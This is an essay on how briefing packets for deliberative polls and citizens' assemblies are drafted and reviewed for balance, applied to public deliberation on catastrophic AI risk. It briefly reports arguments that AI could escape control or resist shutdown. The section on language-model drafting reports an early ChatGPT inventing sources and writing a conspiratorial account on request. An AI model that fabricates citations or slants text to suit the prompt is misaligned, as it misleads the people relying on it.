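# Stakeholder-reviewed briefing materials for public deliberation on catastrophic AI risk

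## Briefing packets in deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

A briefing packet is the written material that the organiser of a public deliberation gives to participants before or during their discussions. The participants are randomly selected members of the public. The packet usually includes a description of the issue, the main proposals for dealing with it, and the arguments for and against each. Because a slanted packet could bias the whole deliberation, organisers commonly ask an advisory committee of stakeholders and experts with differing views to review the text before participants see it.

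Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies both use briefing packets, but they produce different results. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample, give its members balanced information and time to discuss the issue with experts and each other, then survey them again and report the percentages before and after. A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected group that meets over several days or weekends and writes recommendations. In the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, an example in the essay *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, 150 members met over seven weekends and wrote 149 proposals.

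Participants in a deliberative poll answer a questionnaire individually and do not have to agree with each other. The organiser sets the questions beforehand, so the drafters know what the briefing packet must cover. Members of a citizens' assembly have to agree on the wording of their recommendations, and they may ask for evidence the drafters did not anticipate. For example, a poll on a proposal to license AI developers might show support rising from 50% to 60%, while an assembly might endorse licences for only the largest companies and explain why.

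The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* counts more than 150 of them in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. Fishkin owns the trademark and has directed or advised all of them, so much of the evidence about the method comes from people who run it. No one owns the citizens' assembly in this way. *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*, from DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes such forums, puts the number of assemblies, citizens' juries and related forums at over 1,000 worldwide.

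### Why participants need a packet

Most people know little about most public issues and have little reason to learn more, which social scientists call rational ignorance. One vote almost never decides an election, so a citizen who spends a month studying pension reform gives up that time and almost certainly doesn't change the result. An ordinary opinion poll records whatever people happen to think when the interviewer calls.

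Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, see a wider problem behind this. As democracies have given the public more direct say through referendums and primary elections, they have moved decisions from people who discuss them at some length to people who mostly do not. Fishkin's idea was to raise the level of discussion for a random sample only. Everyone has an equal chance of selection, and those who agree to take part have a reason to study because they know they will appear at a public, usually televised event.

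Participants receive the packet at home, then spend a weekend alternating between small groups and plenary sessions, where they question panels of experts and policymakers. Trained moderators lead the small groups, and part of their job is to make sure each group discusses all the major proposals and arguments in the packet. The packet therefore sets the agenda as well as informing participants, and moderators have no duty to raise an argument that the drafters leave out.

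People learn at these events. Before a 1999 deliberative poll on whether Australia should become a republic, 16% of participants knew how a prime minister could remove a president under the proposal; afterwards 73% did. Support for the republic rose by 16 points. Danish participants in a 2000 poll on the euro hardly changed their voting intentions, and Fishkin and Luskin suppose that six earlier referendums on Europe had already taught them most of what they needed. These results come from whole events, including the discussion and the experts, so they don't isolate the effect of the packet. Still, if the explanation for Denmark is right, information matters most where participants start out knowing least. That may apply to catastrophic AI risk, since many people have used a chatbot but far fewer have read a technical argument about whether such a system could escape human control.

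### Accuracy and balance

The sponsor of a deliberation is the government, company or foundation that commissions or pays for it. The organiser runs it and employs or directs the people who draft the briefing packet. In deliberative polls, according to Fishkin and Luskin, an advisory board of stakeholders typically vets the packet for balance and accuracy. A reviewer signs off by explicitly approving the final text, and has a veto if they can keep a statement out of the packet or stop the packet's publication. The rules may grant a veto, or it may exist only in practice, because the organiser needs that reviewer to stay involved.

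Accuracy means that the packet's factual statements are correct and properly sourced. Balance means that each serious position gets its strongest case, in terms its holders accept. The positions need not get equal space, since one may take a page to explain and another a paragraph. Fishkin and Luskin use a less demanding standard, which asks that each argument be met with contrary arguments and that all points of view held by significant portions of the population receive attention. A weak reply would satisfy the first condition, and the second might not cover a view that is common among specialists but rare among the public.

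A text can be accurate and still unbalanced. Suppose the drafters of a packet on AI wrote, "In seventy years of research, no AI system has caused a catastrophe that killed millions of people." A fact-checker would approve this sentence, but on its own it favours one side, because readers will infer that such a catastrophe is unlikely. People who fear one mostly expect it from systems more capable than those now in use, so they too would predict that none has happened yet. The drafters could fix the passage by adding who holds this view and why. This addition would be an attributed statement, which reports a view without asserting it, so a sceptic on the advisory committee could approve it as a fair report without conceding anything about the danger.

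### Catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or harm of similar scale. People might cause such harm by misusing AI, for example to plan an attack on a country's power grid. An AI system might also cause it by acting against its developers' intentions if they could not stop it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable systems, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that these companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and warned of "a real risk" that capabilities would then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, spoke of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months.

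Another expert might look at the same systems and put the chance of a takeover in that period at almost zero. The two would then have a dispute about the risk, disagreeing over whether the danger exists, how likely it is and what counts as evidence for it. In a dispute about remedies, all sides accept that there is a problem but disagree over what to do about it. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, in a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier*, calls the problem real but warns that measures to slow AI down will work only if they are international, and that bad ones could make things worse. Someone equally worried who wanted one country to start at once would have a dispute with him about remedies.

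Political arguments often mix claims about the danger with claims about remedies. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and President Trump rejected the idea. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Trump's reply, which was mostly about remedies. He said that guardrails are possible, but that the United States leads China in AI and should keep its lead. He also blamed "negative forces" for raising the matter, which sounds more like doubt about the danger.

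The difference matters in practice for briefing packets because the method developed around proposed remedies. Fishkin and Luskin describe the document as a set of the major arguments for and against policy proposals. These arguments contain factual information, which they treat as beyond debate, and empirical premises, which they call "relatively debatable". For catastrophic AI risk, the most debatable premise is the one the proposals depend on, that AI poses such a risk.

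### A proposed assembly on the pace of AI

American opinion on AI in 2026 leans towards caution, though how far depends on the question. Hendrix found that in five national polls, each worded differently, between 55% and 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites majorities for immediate federal regulation (57%) and for a pause in AI development and data centre construction (63%). A deliberation is meant to show what the same people would think after hearing the case against a pause, which these polls cannot do.

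*Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) describes a national public assembly on high-risk AI in the United States. The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to include community assemblies and global citizen deliberation in international AI governance. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), by Hélène Landemore, Audrey Tang and Andrew Sorota, made a general case for random selection. Landemore, a political scientist at Yale University, and Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first digital minister, published the most ambitious plan for an assembly on AI in September 2026. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity, be independent of AI companies and national governments, and help slow the development of dangerously powerful AI.

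Landemore and Tang start from two nested races, one among AI companies and one between the United States and China. American companies and officials argue against binding regulation mainly by warning that China would win. Landemore and Tang think these races are closer to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Many people instead describe such races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do.

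For example, if a share of the stag is worth ten to each hunter and a hare is worth two, staying is the better bet for any hunter who thinks the chance that all the others will stay is above one in five. Below that, the hare is the better bet, even though everyone would rather have the stag. The hunters therefore don't need a ruler to force them to stay if they have good reason to trust one another. In the comparison, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is the temporary lead that one company or country gains by racing on.

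All this depends on how the players rank the two prizes. Landemore and Tang rank the shared slowdown first because a lead "might ruin everyone, the leader included". A government that thought ruin far-fetched could rank a lead first, valuing the hare at twelve, and no assurance about the other hunters would then persuade it to stay in the hunt. The case for the assembly therefore depends partly on one side of the dispute about the risk, and members would presumably want to hear both sides argued.

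Somebody would have to inform the participants. Landemore and Tang say that assurance requires verification and a witness credible to all parties. For verification, they look first to independent evaluators, who could report whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised these evaluators access like that of employees. But the companies engage the evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so Landemore and Tang argue that the findings cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

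If evaluators paid by the companies cannot reassure Beijing about an American system, a briefing packet that relies on their findings will not do so either, however fairly its drafters write. Assembly members could not inspect a frontier system themselves, and much of what they read about it would have to come from company staff or people the companies had let in. An assembly can therefore choose its members and raise its money without help from any company or government and still depend on them for its facts.

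A few weeks earlier, Landemore had been readier to work through the companies. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) proposed a global consultation in three tiers. AI models would first question huge numbers of people on the companies' own platforms and draft a statement of what the public wants from AI. Participants would then discuss the statement with one another online, with AI facilitators. Local and national assemblies would follow, and finally a global assembly could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts. Landemore chose the platforms for their speed and reach, but granted that the models are not neutral. *The Economist* had compared 25 of them with the World Values Survey and found that their values were often more extreme than the average respondent's.

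The August consultation would have asked what AI should do for people, what nobody should ever allow it to do and who should govern it. People can begin to answer those questions from experience, but it is harder to judge from experience how fast frontier AI should advance. Tang does not want to slow everything, and in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026) compared AI tools to vehicles ranging from bicycles to rockets. Tang considers translation known to be safe and wants it to keep accelerating, but wants computing power meant for poorly understood systems to go to safe uses instead. Someone has to decide which systems belong in each category before anyone can apply this rule.

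### What an assembly should decide

That sorting is technical work, and some supporters of assemblies would leave it to others. In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a forum post from August, Xiyue (2026) separates four tasks. An assembly is well suited to articulating values, including how much risk a society will bear and for what purposes, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. It is badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, because the work is urgent and specialised and sharing the details with a large group could be dangerous. It cannot run an emergency response, but it can set limits in advance on what officials may do.

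Xiyue objects that the task is a poor fit for a body that meets slowly and lacks specialist training, not that citizens are incapable of grasping the basics of an incident. Advocates of a wider public role do not necessarily disagree. In *AI governance*, DemocracyNext holds that questions about AI are "not just technical" but also political and social. In the podcast interview *Scaling Laws*, Landemore (2026) opposed leaving decisions about AI's purpose and limits solely to elected officials, technical experts and the companies. Both positions leave room for expert advice.

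The pace of AI development is hard to place in this scheme because it mixes how much risk people will accept with how much risk there is. A member might accept a one-in-a-million chance of losing control of AI but refuse a one-in-ten chance. That member has settled the question of values but still cannot vote on the pace until somebody says which figure is nearer the truth. If assemblies leave that judgment to experts, drafters will have to report the experts' answer in the packet. They can do so in a sentence when the experts agree. On catastrophic AI risk, they would have to report widely differing answers to members whose remit excludes choosing between them.

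## How a packet is drafted, reviewed and revised

A deliberative poll takes six months to a year to organise, and work on the briefing packet continues for most of that time. *Participatory Methods Toolkit* (Elliott, 2005), a Belgian manual for practitioners, sets out a six-month schedule. The organiser starts on the packet in the first month and has a working draft by the third. The advisory committee approves it in the fourth month, the printer gets it in the fifth, and participants receive it in the sixth, at least a week before they meet. Slant can enter at every step, and it is harder for a reviewer to remove when it enters early.

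### The question, the proposals and the first draft

The sponsor supplies the question, and Elliott observes that sponsors generally have a vested interest in the issue. A ministry that asks "How should the government license advanced AI?" has already decided that there will be licences. Reviewers who arrive later can improve the arguments about what kind of licence to have, but they have little room to argue against licensing. Elliott recommends finding co-sponsors on all sides of the issue and an organiser whom the public sees as unbiased. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, who studied 289 deliberations for the OECD in 2020, repeat practitioners' advice to give participants a dilemma instead of a solution, and to test the wording on somebody outside the organising team.

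They also reprint a checklist that rules out issues that are solely technical or need only a yes-or-no answer. "Could AI cause a catastrophe?" is largely technical and invites a yes or no. An organiser who follows the checklist will therefore ask what to do about AI, and the drafters' material on the danger itself will probably end up as background.

The organiser then turns the question into a list of proposals, after talking to stakeholders of different persuasions. Elliott wants a short description of each proposal, an account of what it would mean for communities, governments and industries, and pros and cons in ordinary language. There should be at least three proposals, since a choice between two tends to polarise the discussion. (The manual's own example, on air pollution, has only two. Beneath them the publishers printed an editor's note asking the author to add another, so comments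 can evidently get lost even in a book on how to handle them.)

A deliberative poll cannot measure support for a proposal that nobody listed. Suppose a packet on AI offers licences, voluntary standards or no new rules. Participants who come to favour an international ban on training the largest systems can say so in their small groups, but they cannot record that view on the final questionnaire. For a 2019 poll described in Participedia's *America in One Room* (2022), the organisers chose five issues by asking voters which mattered most, but someone still had to choose the 47 proposals under those issues.

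The organiser's staff, or writers they hire, read the literature and write the first draft. Their most important choice may be what to present as background and what as argument, because participants are likely to read a sentence as fact in the background and as somebody's opinion in a list of arguments. A worried researcher would put "AI systems are becoming harder to control" in the background, while a sceptic would list it as an argument.

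### Comments, testing and the survey

Elliott brings in the advisory committee in the second month, well before there is a draft to review, to explain the issue and the various positions to the drafters. In the fourth month, its members read the text and decide whether it is fair. The drafters and the committee may exchange several versions. If two reviewers demand opposite changes, the outcome depends on the committee's decision rules, but drafters will be tempted to look for words that neither reviewer minds. "Could kill millions" and "is most unlikely to kill anyone" may both become "raises serious concerns", which leaves out how likely and how severe the harm might be. Including both claims with attribution would take more space but show participants the disagreement.

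Elliott recommends writing for an eighth-grade reader (about 13 or 14 years old) and testing drafts on focus groups of ordinary readers at least once, preferably several times. The groups help the organiser check the vocabulary and whether each option looks like a credible choice to people on all sides.

On Elliott's schedule, the focus groups meet in the third month, before the committee approves the materials. That is the right order, because simplifying a sentence can change its meaning and the committee can then check the new wording. If a draft read "Experts' estimates range from almost zero to more than one in two", an editor might shorten it to "Experts think there is some risk", which is easier to read but leaves out the disagreement. Elliott plans a final review in the fifth month, before translation and corrections to the typeset pages, so the committee would do well to see the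 proofs too.

Many participants will not read the whole packet. *America in One Room* (2021), the Center for Deliberative Democracy's booklet for that year's poll on climate and energy, opens with a letter from James Fishkin and Larry Diamond of Stanford, who recommend starting with the videos and short summaries and tell participants not to worry if they don't get through the rest. A slanted summary could therefore do more damage than a slanted passage late in the booklet, and reviewers need to see the video scripts too. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also put the booklet and four short videos online, where people outside the committee can check them for mistakes.

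The survey questions have to match the proposals in the packet, but the schedule makes this difficult. Participedia's *Deliberative Polling®* (2009) explains that participants return the first questionnaire before the organiser sends them the packet. Elliott schedules the first survey for the fourth month and the final text for the fifth. If a reviewer points out in the fifth month that "license AI developers" ought to read "license the largest AI developers", participants have already given their opinion of the old wording. The organiser must then choose between printing the better proposal and keeping the before-and-after comparison.

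At the end of the 2019 poll, 74% of participants favoured letting undocumented immigrants stay if they had lived peacefully in the United States for years. The organisers had not asked participants this question beforehand, so they could compare the answers only with those of a control group. Elliott has the advisory committee check the questionnaire along with the packet, which makes sense, but also has the sponsor check both.

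### What the committee has to approve

Fishkin's *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling* lists twelve criteria for consulting the public about gene editing in the wild. One requires the packet to contain "the strongest evidence based arguments that can be found" for and against specified proposals. This is stricter than the standard in Fishkin and Luskin's article, which any contrary argument would satisfy. Another criterion requires an advisory board balanced across points of view to vet both the packet and the proposals. The board therefore has to see the proposals early enough to change them, ideally before anyone drafts the arguments.

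Unlike Fishkin, Elliott requires the committee to verify that the packet is balanced and accurate, and its members to attest to this publicly by letting the organiser print their names in it. The members should be credible experts, neutral ones "if they exist", who together hold a balance of perspectives. Neither author explains what should happen if only one member thinks the text is unfair.

People are likely to disagree about what counts as "evidence" when the subject is AI. Fishkin's own examples suggest that it can cover risks that are hard to assess, although a sceptic could ask the drafters to strike every argument that depends on systems that do not exist yet, because nobody has data on them. Fishkin praises a packet that the physicist Saul Perlmutter's class at Berkeley used for a practice poll on gene drives, a genetic technique for changing or eliminating wild populations. It set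 the hope of controlling mosquitoes, which by some estimates kill more than 700,000 people a year, against risks that are hard to assess, such as the loss of a food source for other species. Fishkin also mentions the Gulf Stream, which scientists know climate change might disrupt, though they cannot say how likely this is or how large the effects would be.

In both cases the drafters can put the uncertainty into the arguments for and against acting. Fishkin wants participants to answer "what is to be done?", and accepts that an expert panel might deserve more weight than a jury of citizens on the likely effects. Contested facts may come up, but he doesn't expect participants to settle them.

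### The America in One Room booklets

Stanford and its partners have used much the same layout in several polls called America in One Room. In 2019 they brought 523 registered voters to Dallas. Helena, a co-organiser, says participants received a 60-page document after filling in the first questionnaire. According to Participedia, policy experts from both parties and an advisory committee "prepared and vetted" it, so it is unclear who wrote the text and who checked it.

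The booklet gave background on each issue and then arguments for and against each proposal. The slides in Siu's *Deliberative Polling on Immigration* report nine proposals on that subject, and the questionnaire had nine matching items. One proposal was to reduce the number of refugees allowed to resettle in the United States. Before the event, 37% of participants were in favour and 40% against; afterwards, 61% were against.

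Two years later the organisers moved online for the poll on climate and energy, which had 962 participants and, Tyson and Mendonca (2021) report, 72 substantive questions. They divided the booklet into four parts, one for each small-group session. Each part opens with background, followed by three-column tables listing each proposal, the arguments for it and the arguments against it. One proposal is that the President and Congress draw up a long-term budget for the energy transition. Supporters get three paragraphs, which cover topics including funding needs and investors. One opponent replies in two sentences that nobody can predict costs over thirty years and that the threat is too serious to count them. The basic design has changed little since. *America in One Room* (2025) describes a poll of 175 Pennsylvania voters, with a control group of 502.

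The layout depends on people agreeing on the background and on somebody already knowing the options. For climate change, the organisers could defend the first assumption. They write that 97% of climate scientists agree that human activity is raising temperatures. They then briefly ask whether all of this might be wrong, and give one sentence to scientists who argue that the models are too crude, that human activity is not a major factor or that the harms are exaggerated. In the next sentence, they write that an overwhelming majority of scientists disagree. The packet attributes these claims to the doubters but omits the evidence they would offer.

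The proposals follow from that background. Participants compared four energy "pathways", all of which reach net zero by 2050, meaning that the country would remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits. Participants who thought the target was a mistake could only give all four pathways low ratings. Even the argument for leaving the matter to the free market assumes the goal, since supporters promise progress "at the rate that is required".

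The drafters of a packet on AI have no figure comparable to that 97% to rely on. If they present the danger as background information, one side will dispute that page before reading the proposals. They could instead give the danger its own row in the table, perhaps headed "AI could escape human control within ten years", with arguments for and against.

The matching survey question has a precedent. In 2019 the organisers asked participants whether they agreed with several disputed claims, including that a wealth tax would lead many of the richest taxpayers to leave the country. Fishkin's criteria call for such questions because the answers help explain why people support or oppose a policy. But the 2019 claims were side issues. A participant could doubt that the rich would leave and still oppose the tax for another reason, whereas someone who sees no danger from AI has little reason to weigh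 up three ways of averting it.

The climate booklet was reviewed extensively, but the organisers describe the review in different ways. In their opening letter, they tell participants that experts with different perspectives vetted the text for balance and accuracy. Helena writes of a "bipartisan Advisory Council". The acknowledgements, on page 56, list more than 30 expert advisers, from Shell as well as from environmental groups, and state that reviewing the materials "does not denote an endorsement". Review on those terms falls well short of the public attestation that Elliott wants, and a participant who read only the letter would not know about the disclaimer. Five of the advisers also sat on the steering committee and were due to answer participants' questions as panellists, so they reviewed a text for which they already had some responsibility.

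At least one mistake got past all these readers. The summary attributes 13% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions to the United States and 30% to China, but a later chart gives the same percentages for carbon dioxide alone. The mistake makes little difference to the argument, but it suggests that people reading for bias may not be checking the figures, so an organiser might be wise to have someone else check them.

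### Written material in citizens' assemblies

Citizens' assemblies depend less on a single document. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė had information on how participants learned about the issue in 157 deliberations of various kinds, including polls. Experts came to the meetings in 79% of them. Participants received something to read before the first meeting in only 48%, and substantial reading between meetings in 31%. The organisers, who often aren't experts on the issue, choose the material and only "sometimes" have the help of an advisory group.

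A briefing packet can be long. A handbook from the newDemocracy Foundation and the UN Democracy Fund, cited by Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, recommends 50 to 200 pages for citizens' juries, a smaller kind of assembly. No member is expected to read everything, but the group should cover it all between them. The 2019 America in One Room booklet, at 60 pages, would be near the lower end of that range.

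Assemblies also have more time to make up for a poor packet. They meet for nearly 19 days on average, compared with 1.6 for a deliberative poll, and members who find the material one-sided can often ask for more. In 35% of the 157 deliberations, participants had the right to request information or invite speakers. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė suggest that organisers ask members at the outset, and again after each learning session, what they need to know and whom they trust to tell them. This gives members some of the drafters' control over what material is selected, but they will not ask for arguments they have never heard of.

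In its guide to running assemblies, DemocracyNext has a "content group" of experts with differing views write the packet and draw up the list of speakers. In a deliberative poll, such experts mostly comment on a draft. Opponents who write together may catch slant sooner, but the guide includes no separate committee to vet their work. The project team that appoints the group includes representatives of the public authority that commissioned the assembly, so the sponsor has some say in who writes. As a safeguard, DemocracyNext wants organisers to disclose who is in the group and to publish the briefing documents and the evidence that others submit.

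Outside submissions can be too numerous for members to read. The Irish assembly that considered abortion received 13,075. Its organisers published about 12,200 of them online and gave members a random sample of 300. Choosing at random guarded against accusations that the organisers had picked the ones they liked. But a random sample reproduces any imbalance among the people who wrote in, and it can easily leave out the best argument on either side.

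### Packets drafted by language models

A language model can draft a packet in minutes. In *How AI could help citizens' assemblies make well-informed decisions*, Mowbray, a former public policy student at the University of Bath, describes asking what seems to have been an early version of ChatGPT for briefings of the kind an assembly might use. Mowbray judged the results, and no participants read them. The briefing on assisted dying clearly summarized the main ethical and legal considerations, but it left out case studies and personal testimony, which people tend to draw on when they deliberate. Many of the sources it listed did not exist.

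ChatGPT's answers also tended to agree with the prompt's stance. When Mowbray asked for a conspiratorial account of 15-minute cities, a planning idea that puts shops and services within a short walk of people's homes, ChatGPT wrote one that was original and plausible.

Newer models can look up and open the documents they cite, so invented sources are probably a smaller problem now. Models' tendency to follow the prompt may matter more, because the organiser writes the prompt and the sponsor supplies the question behind it. Given the question "How should the government license advanced AI?", a human drafter might complain to the sponsor that it leaves out whether to license AI at all, while a model might write the briefing without raising this. The advisory committee ought therefore to read the prompt along with the draft.

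Practitioners are now experimenting with AI to produce learning materials in several formats. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) supports some of these uses, because long packets mostly reach people with more time and education, and a model can turn the same text into a podcast or a video. It opposes using AI to present "pre-digested conclusions" or to weigh competing perspectives for participants, who then get no practice in doing this themselves. It cites an experiment in which people who used AI for ten minutes on mathematics and reading tasks did worse once they lost access to it.

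Those tasks are fairly different from reading a briefing packet, and a human writer's summary also digests the material for the reader. The objection is strongest when a model is used to decide which side has the better case and participants see only the conclusion. A table of arguments for and against at least leaves that decision to participants, whether a person or a model drafted it.

Chwalisz and colleagues want human experts involved from planning the evidence through to the first draft, to make sure the information is accurate. Organisers also need people to check for balance. A model may write an excellent case for slowing AI down, but only people who want to slow it down can confirm that it is the case they would make. Drafting with ChatGPT or another leading model also creates a conflict of interest on this subject, because the company that built it has a stake in what the public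 concludes about AI.

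## What reviewed texts on AI have told the public about catastrophe

In its *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked 3,610 registered voters to read a briefing on AI, rate arguments for and against several policies, and then say whether they favoured each one. People on opposing sides had reviewed the text, part of which was about AI escaping human control. Respondents took the survey alone and online, so it was not a deliberation.

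Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024) report in *Artificial Intelligence* that experts on each side of the debate read the entire survey. The experts checked whether the briefings were accurate and balanced and whether the arguments were the strongest being made, and the researchers revised the text in response. This process is close to what Fishkin asks for in his criteria for gene editing.

The debate was mostly about regulation. The researchers cite organisations such as the Cato Institute and the Center for Data Innovation for arguments against new rules. But someone can want strict rules for software that screens loan applications and still consider runaway AI a fantasy, so a group of reviewers with balanced views on regulation may all hold the same view on the risk of catastrophe. Kull and colleagues do not name their reviewers, so readers can't tell whether any of them feared a catastrophe.

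### How the briefing described the danger

Respondents first read about what AI is and what it is good for, then about several worries, some of which the drafters called "long term or hypothetical". Bad actors might use AI to take down energy grids or take over military weapons. Some AI experts also feared that people could build highly intelligent, highly autonomous programs that would "become uncontrollable by humans" and do massive harm. Other experts thought such concerns "exaggerated and an overreaction". The drafters promised to return to the subject later and moved on to problems AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and fake videos.

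The researchers reused these sentences a year later in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,202 adults. The passage attributes both views of uncontrollable AI to those who hold them, so a reviewer could approve it without agreeing with either view, but could still object to most of the wording.

Someone who expects a catastrophe soon would want to cut "long term", because experts disagree about the timing as well as the danger. A reader who takes the phrase to mean fifty years has already accepted one side's view of the timing. "Hypothetical" is harder to object to, because no AI system has escaped its operators and killed large numbers of people, and a sceptic could fairly ask for a word that makes this clear.

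However, the drafters applied that word only to harms. In the paragraphs on benefits, they told respondents that AI is widely believed to have the potential to create life-saving drugs, and that experts estimate it "will" add several trillion dollars to the global economy, although most of that gain is also hypothetical. The drafters could have written that some of the feared harms have not happened yet, and that experts disagree about whether and when they could.

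The label also covers two quite different dangers. Many people who dismiss runaway AI take attacks on power grids seriously, and they might not want the drafters to group that concern with one they reject.

The drafters called the worried experts "some AI experts" and the sceptical ones "other experts". Readers cannot tell from this whether the worried experts are three people or half the field. A sceptic might also object that only the worried experts are described as AI experts.

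The worried experts' view gets 53 words and the sceptics' view gets ten. Balance doesn't require equal space, but the ten words give no reason to think the concerns are exaggerated. Sceptics might have argued that operators can switch off a misbehaving program, or that current methods will not produce a system capable of such harm.

The 53 words also include little reasoning. Respondents learn that a program could become uncontrollable, but not why it would resist control. Many worried researchers would explain that it is hard to specify exactly what a system should do, and that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal afterwards. Without such arguments, respondents can only guess which experts are more sensible, and the word "overreaction" encourages them to guess that the worried experts are less so.

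In a policy paper on frontier AI, the UK government gave slightly more of the sceptics' case. It wrote that there is too little evidence to rule out an existential threat, but that many experts consider one highly unlikely. It then listed some of what would have to happen first, including AI systems outpacing the measures meant to contain them. A reviewer worried about catastrophe would object that the passage attributes only the sceptical view to "many experts". Still, it gives readers a claim to consider as well as a report of what many experts believe.

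### The treaty on large-scale AI

In 2024 the Maryland drafters returned to the subject, as they had promised. They randomly divided the sample into thirds, and two of the thirds, about 2,400 people, received a section on "large-scale AI programs" that included roughly 150 words on the danger. The account of uncontrollable AI was almost the same as before, but the sceptics' reply was stronger. Respondents now read that some AI experts said these fears were "neither realistic nor based on any evidence".

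The next sentence described a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, in which more than half of the AI experts saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes from AI, possibly even human extinction. The section gives no other figure for the likelihood of catastrophe.

A sceptic would object to where the figure appears. It comes straight after the claim that the fears have no evidence behind them, so it works as a rebuttal, and respondents are likely to read it as neutral information because it is in the briefing. The figure describes what experts believe, which a sceptic need not accept as evidence about AI. The drafters could have mentioned that an expert who answered 5% also thought there was a 95% chance of avoiding those outcomes. A worried reviewer would insist on keeping the figure, since the rest of the passage gives readers no idea whether the danger is one in a million or one in two.

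The sentence is also unclear, even though experts from each side read the text. Respondents read about the chance that AI "could be developed to the point that it could cause" such outcomes. Because of the double "could", this might mean the chance that a catastrophe will happen, or only the chance that people will build something capable of causing one. These probabilities can differ widely. Nuclear arsenals, for example, are certainly capable of killing millions of people, but few would say they are certain to do so.

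The drafters then described a treaty under which member countries would write rules to ensure that human operators can always shut down large-scale AI systems, that the systems are secure against hacking and misuse, and that they do not cause major unintended problems. An international agency would inspect each country's projects. The drafters based the treaty on proposals by OpenAI, the researchers Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres.

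Respondents rated one argument for the treaty and one against it. Supporters argued that an AI problem in one country could easily become a problem for all. Hackers might use AI to take down electrical grids, or somebody might use deepfakes to interfere in another country's politics. AI programs might "go rogue", decide that humans threatened their survival and try to kill us. 85% of respondents found this argument convincing, but someone who worried only about electrical grids could have given the same answer as someone who feared extinction. A worried reviewer might also have wanted to replace the part about rogue programs because it sounds like the plot of a film.

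Opponents argued that AI is nothing like the nuclear and biochemical weapons that treaties already cover. They said private businesses develop most AI and can do so almost anywhere, so inspectors would need sweeping powers over private property, which would violate national sovereignty. Of the respondents, 58% found this convincing. Because the argument only addressed the proposed remedy, respondents who considered runaway AI a fantasy had no argument to rate that expressed their view, and only one sentence in the briefing supported it.

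The opponents were also disputing a statement in the briefing itself. The drafters had written that the treaty was modelled on earlier ones for "potentially dangerous technologies" such as nuclear weapons. This describes the proposal accurately, but it also suggests that the dangers are comparable, and a sceptic would have preferred to see it listed among the arguments in favour.

In the end 77% favoured the treaty, including 71% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats. Kull and colleagues report this as support for an international organisation with "intrusive powers". Respondents had just read about the inspections, but the final question mentioned only a treaty to regulate large-scale AI. The researchers did not ask how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was, so the 77% includes an unknown number who saw little danger of one and liked the treaty for other reasons.

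The Program for Public Consultation asked about the treaty again in 2026, in a series of surveys covering many topics. Its questionnaire for competitive states and districts, *Common Ground in the Battleground* (2026), covers the treaty in one line, with no briefing, arguments or mention of catastrophe. The programme's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that support ranged from 70% to 84% in those states and districts. In a national survey of 2,509 adults, it was 77%, the same as in 2024.

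The comparison does not show whether the 2024 briefing made a difference, because the earlier respondents were registered voters, the later ones were adults in general, and two years of news about AI came in between. National support was seven points higher among Republicans in 2026 and two points lower among Democrats. The treaty was also likely to do well because the researchers chose questions that had already won support from both parties in surveys with full briefings, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds* (2026). The 2026 results still show that people will support such a treaty in large numbers without first reading about runaway AI.

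### The promise in the 2025 survey

In 2025 the drafters again told respondents that they would address the long-term concerns later. They then asked about testing AI programs before use, auditing programs already in use, disclosing training data, labelling deepfakes, banning deepfakes from campaign advertisements and banning autonomous weapons. They had dropped the treaty on large-scale AI, and the survey ended without a question about losing control of AI.

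The experts in the briefing feared programs that nobody could control, but the questions on autonomous weapons were about systems that commanders would deliberately allow to fire without a human decision. The drafters may have thought that these questions kept the promise, because supporters of a ban asked respondents to imagine thousands of drones firing on a city and warned that the weapons might malfunction or that an enemy might hack them.

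The Program for Public Consultation doesn't explain the omission in its press release, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or in its summary of the results, *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). The press release presents the five domestic policies as proposals under consideration in Congress. But the researchers kept an international treaty on autonomous weapons, so a focus on Congress would not explain why they dropped the other treaty. They also dropped a proposed federal agency for AI, so perhaps they were shortening the survey and forgot to delete the sentence that announced the missing section.

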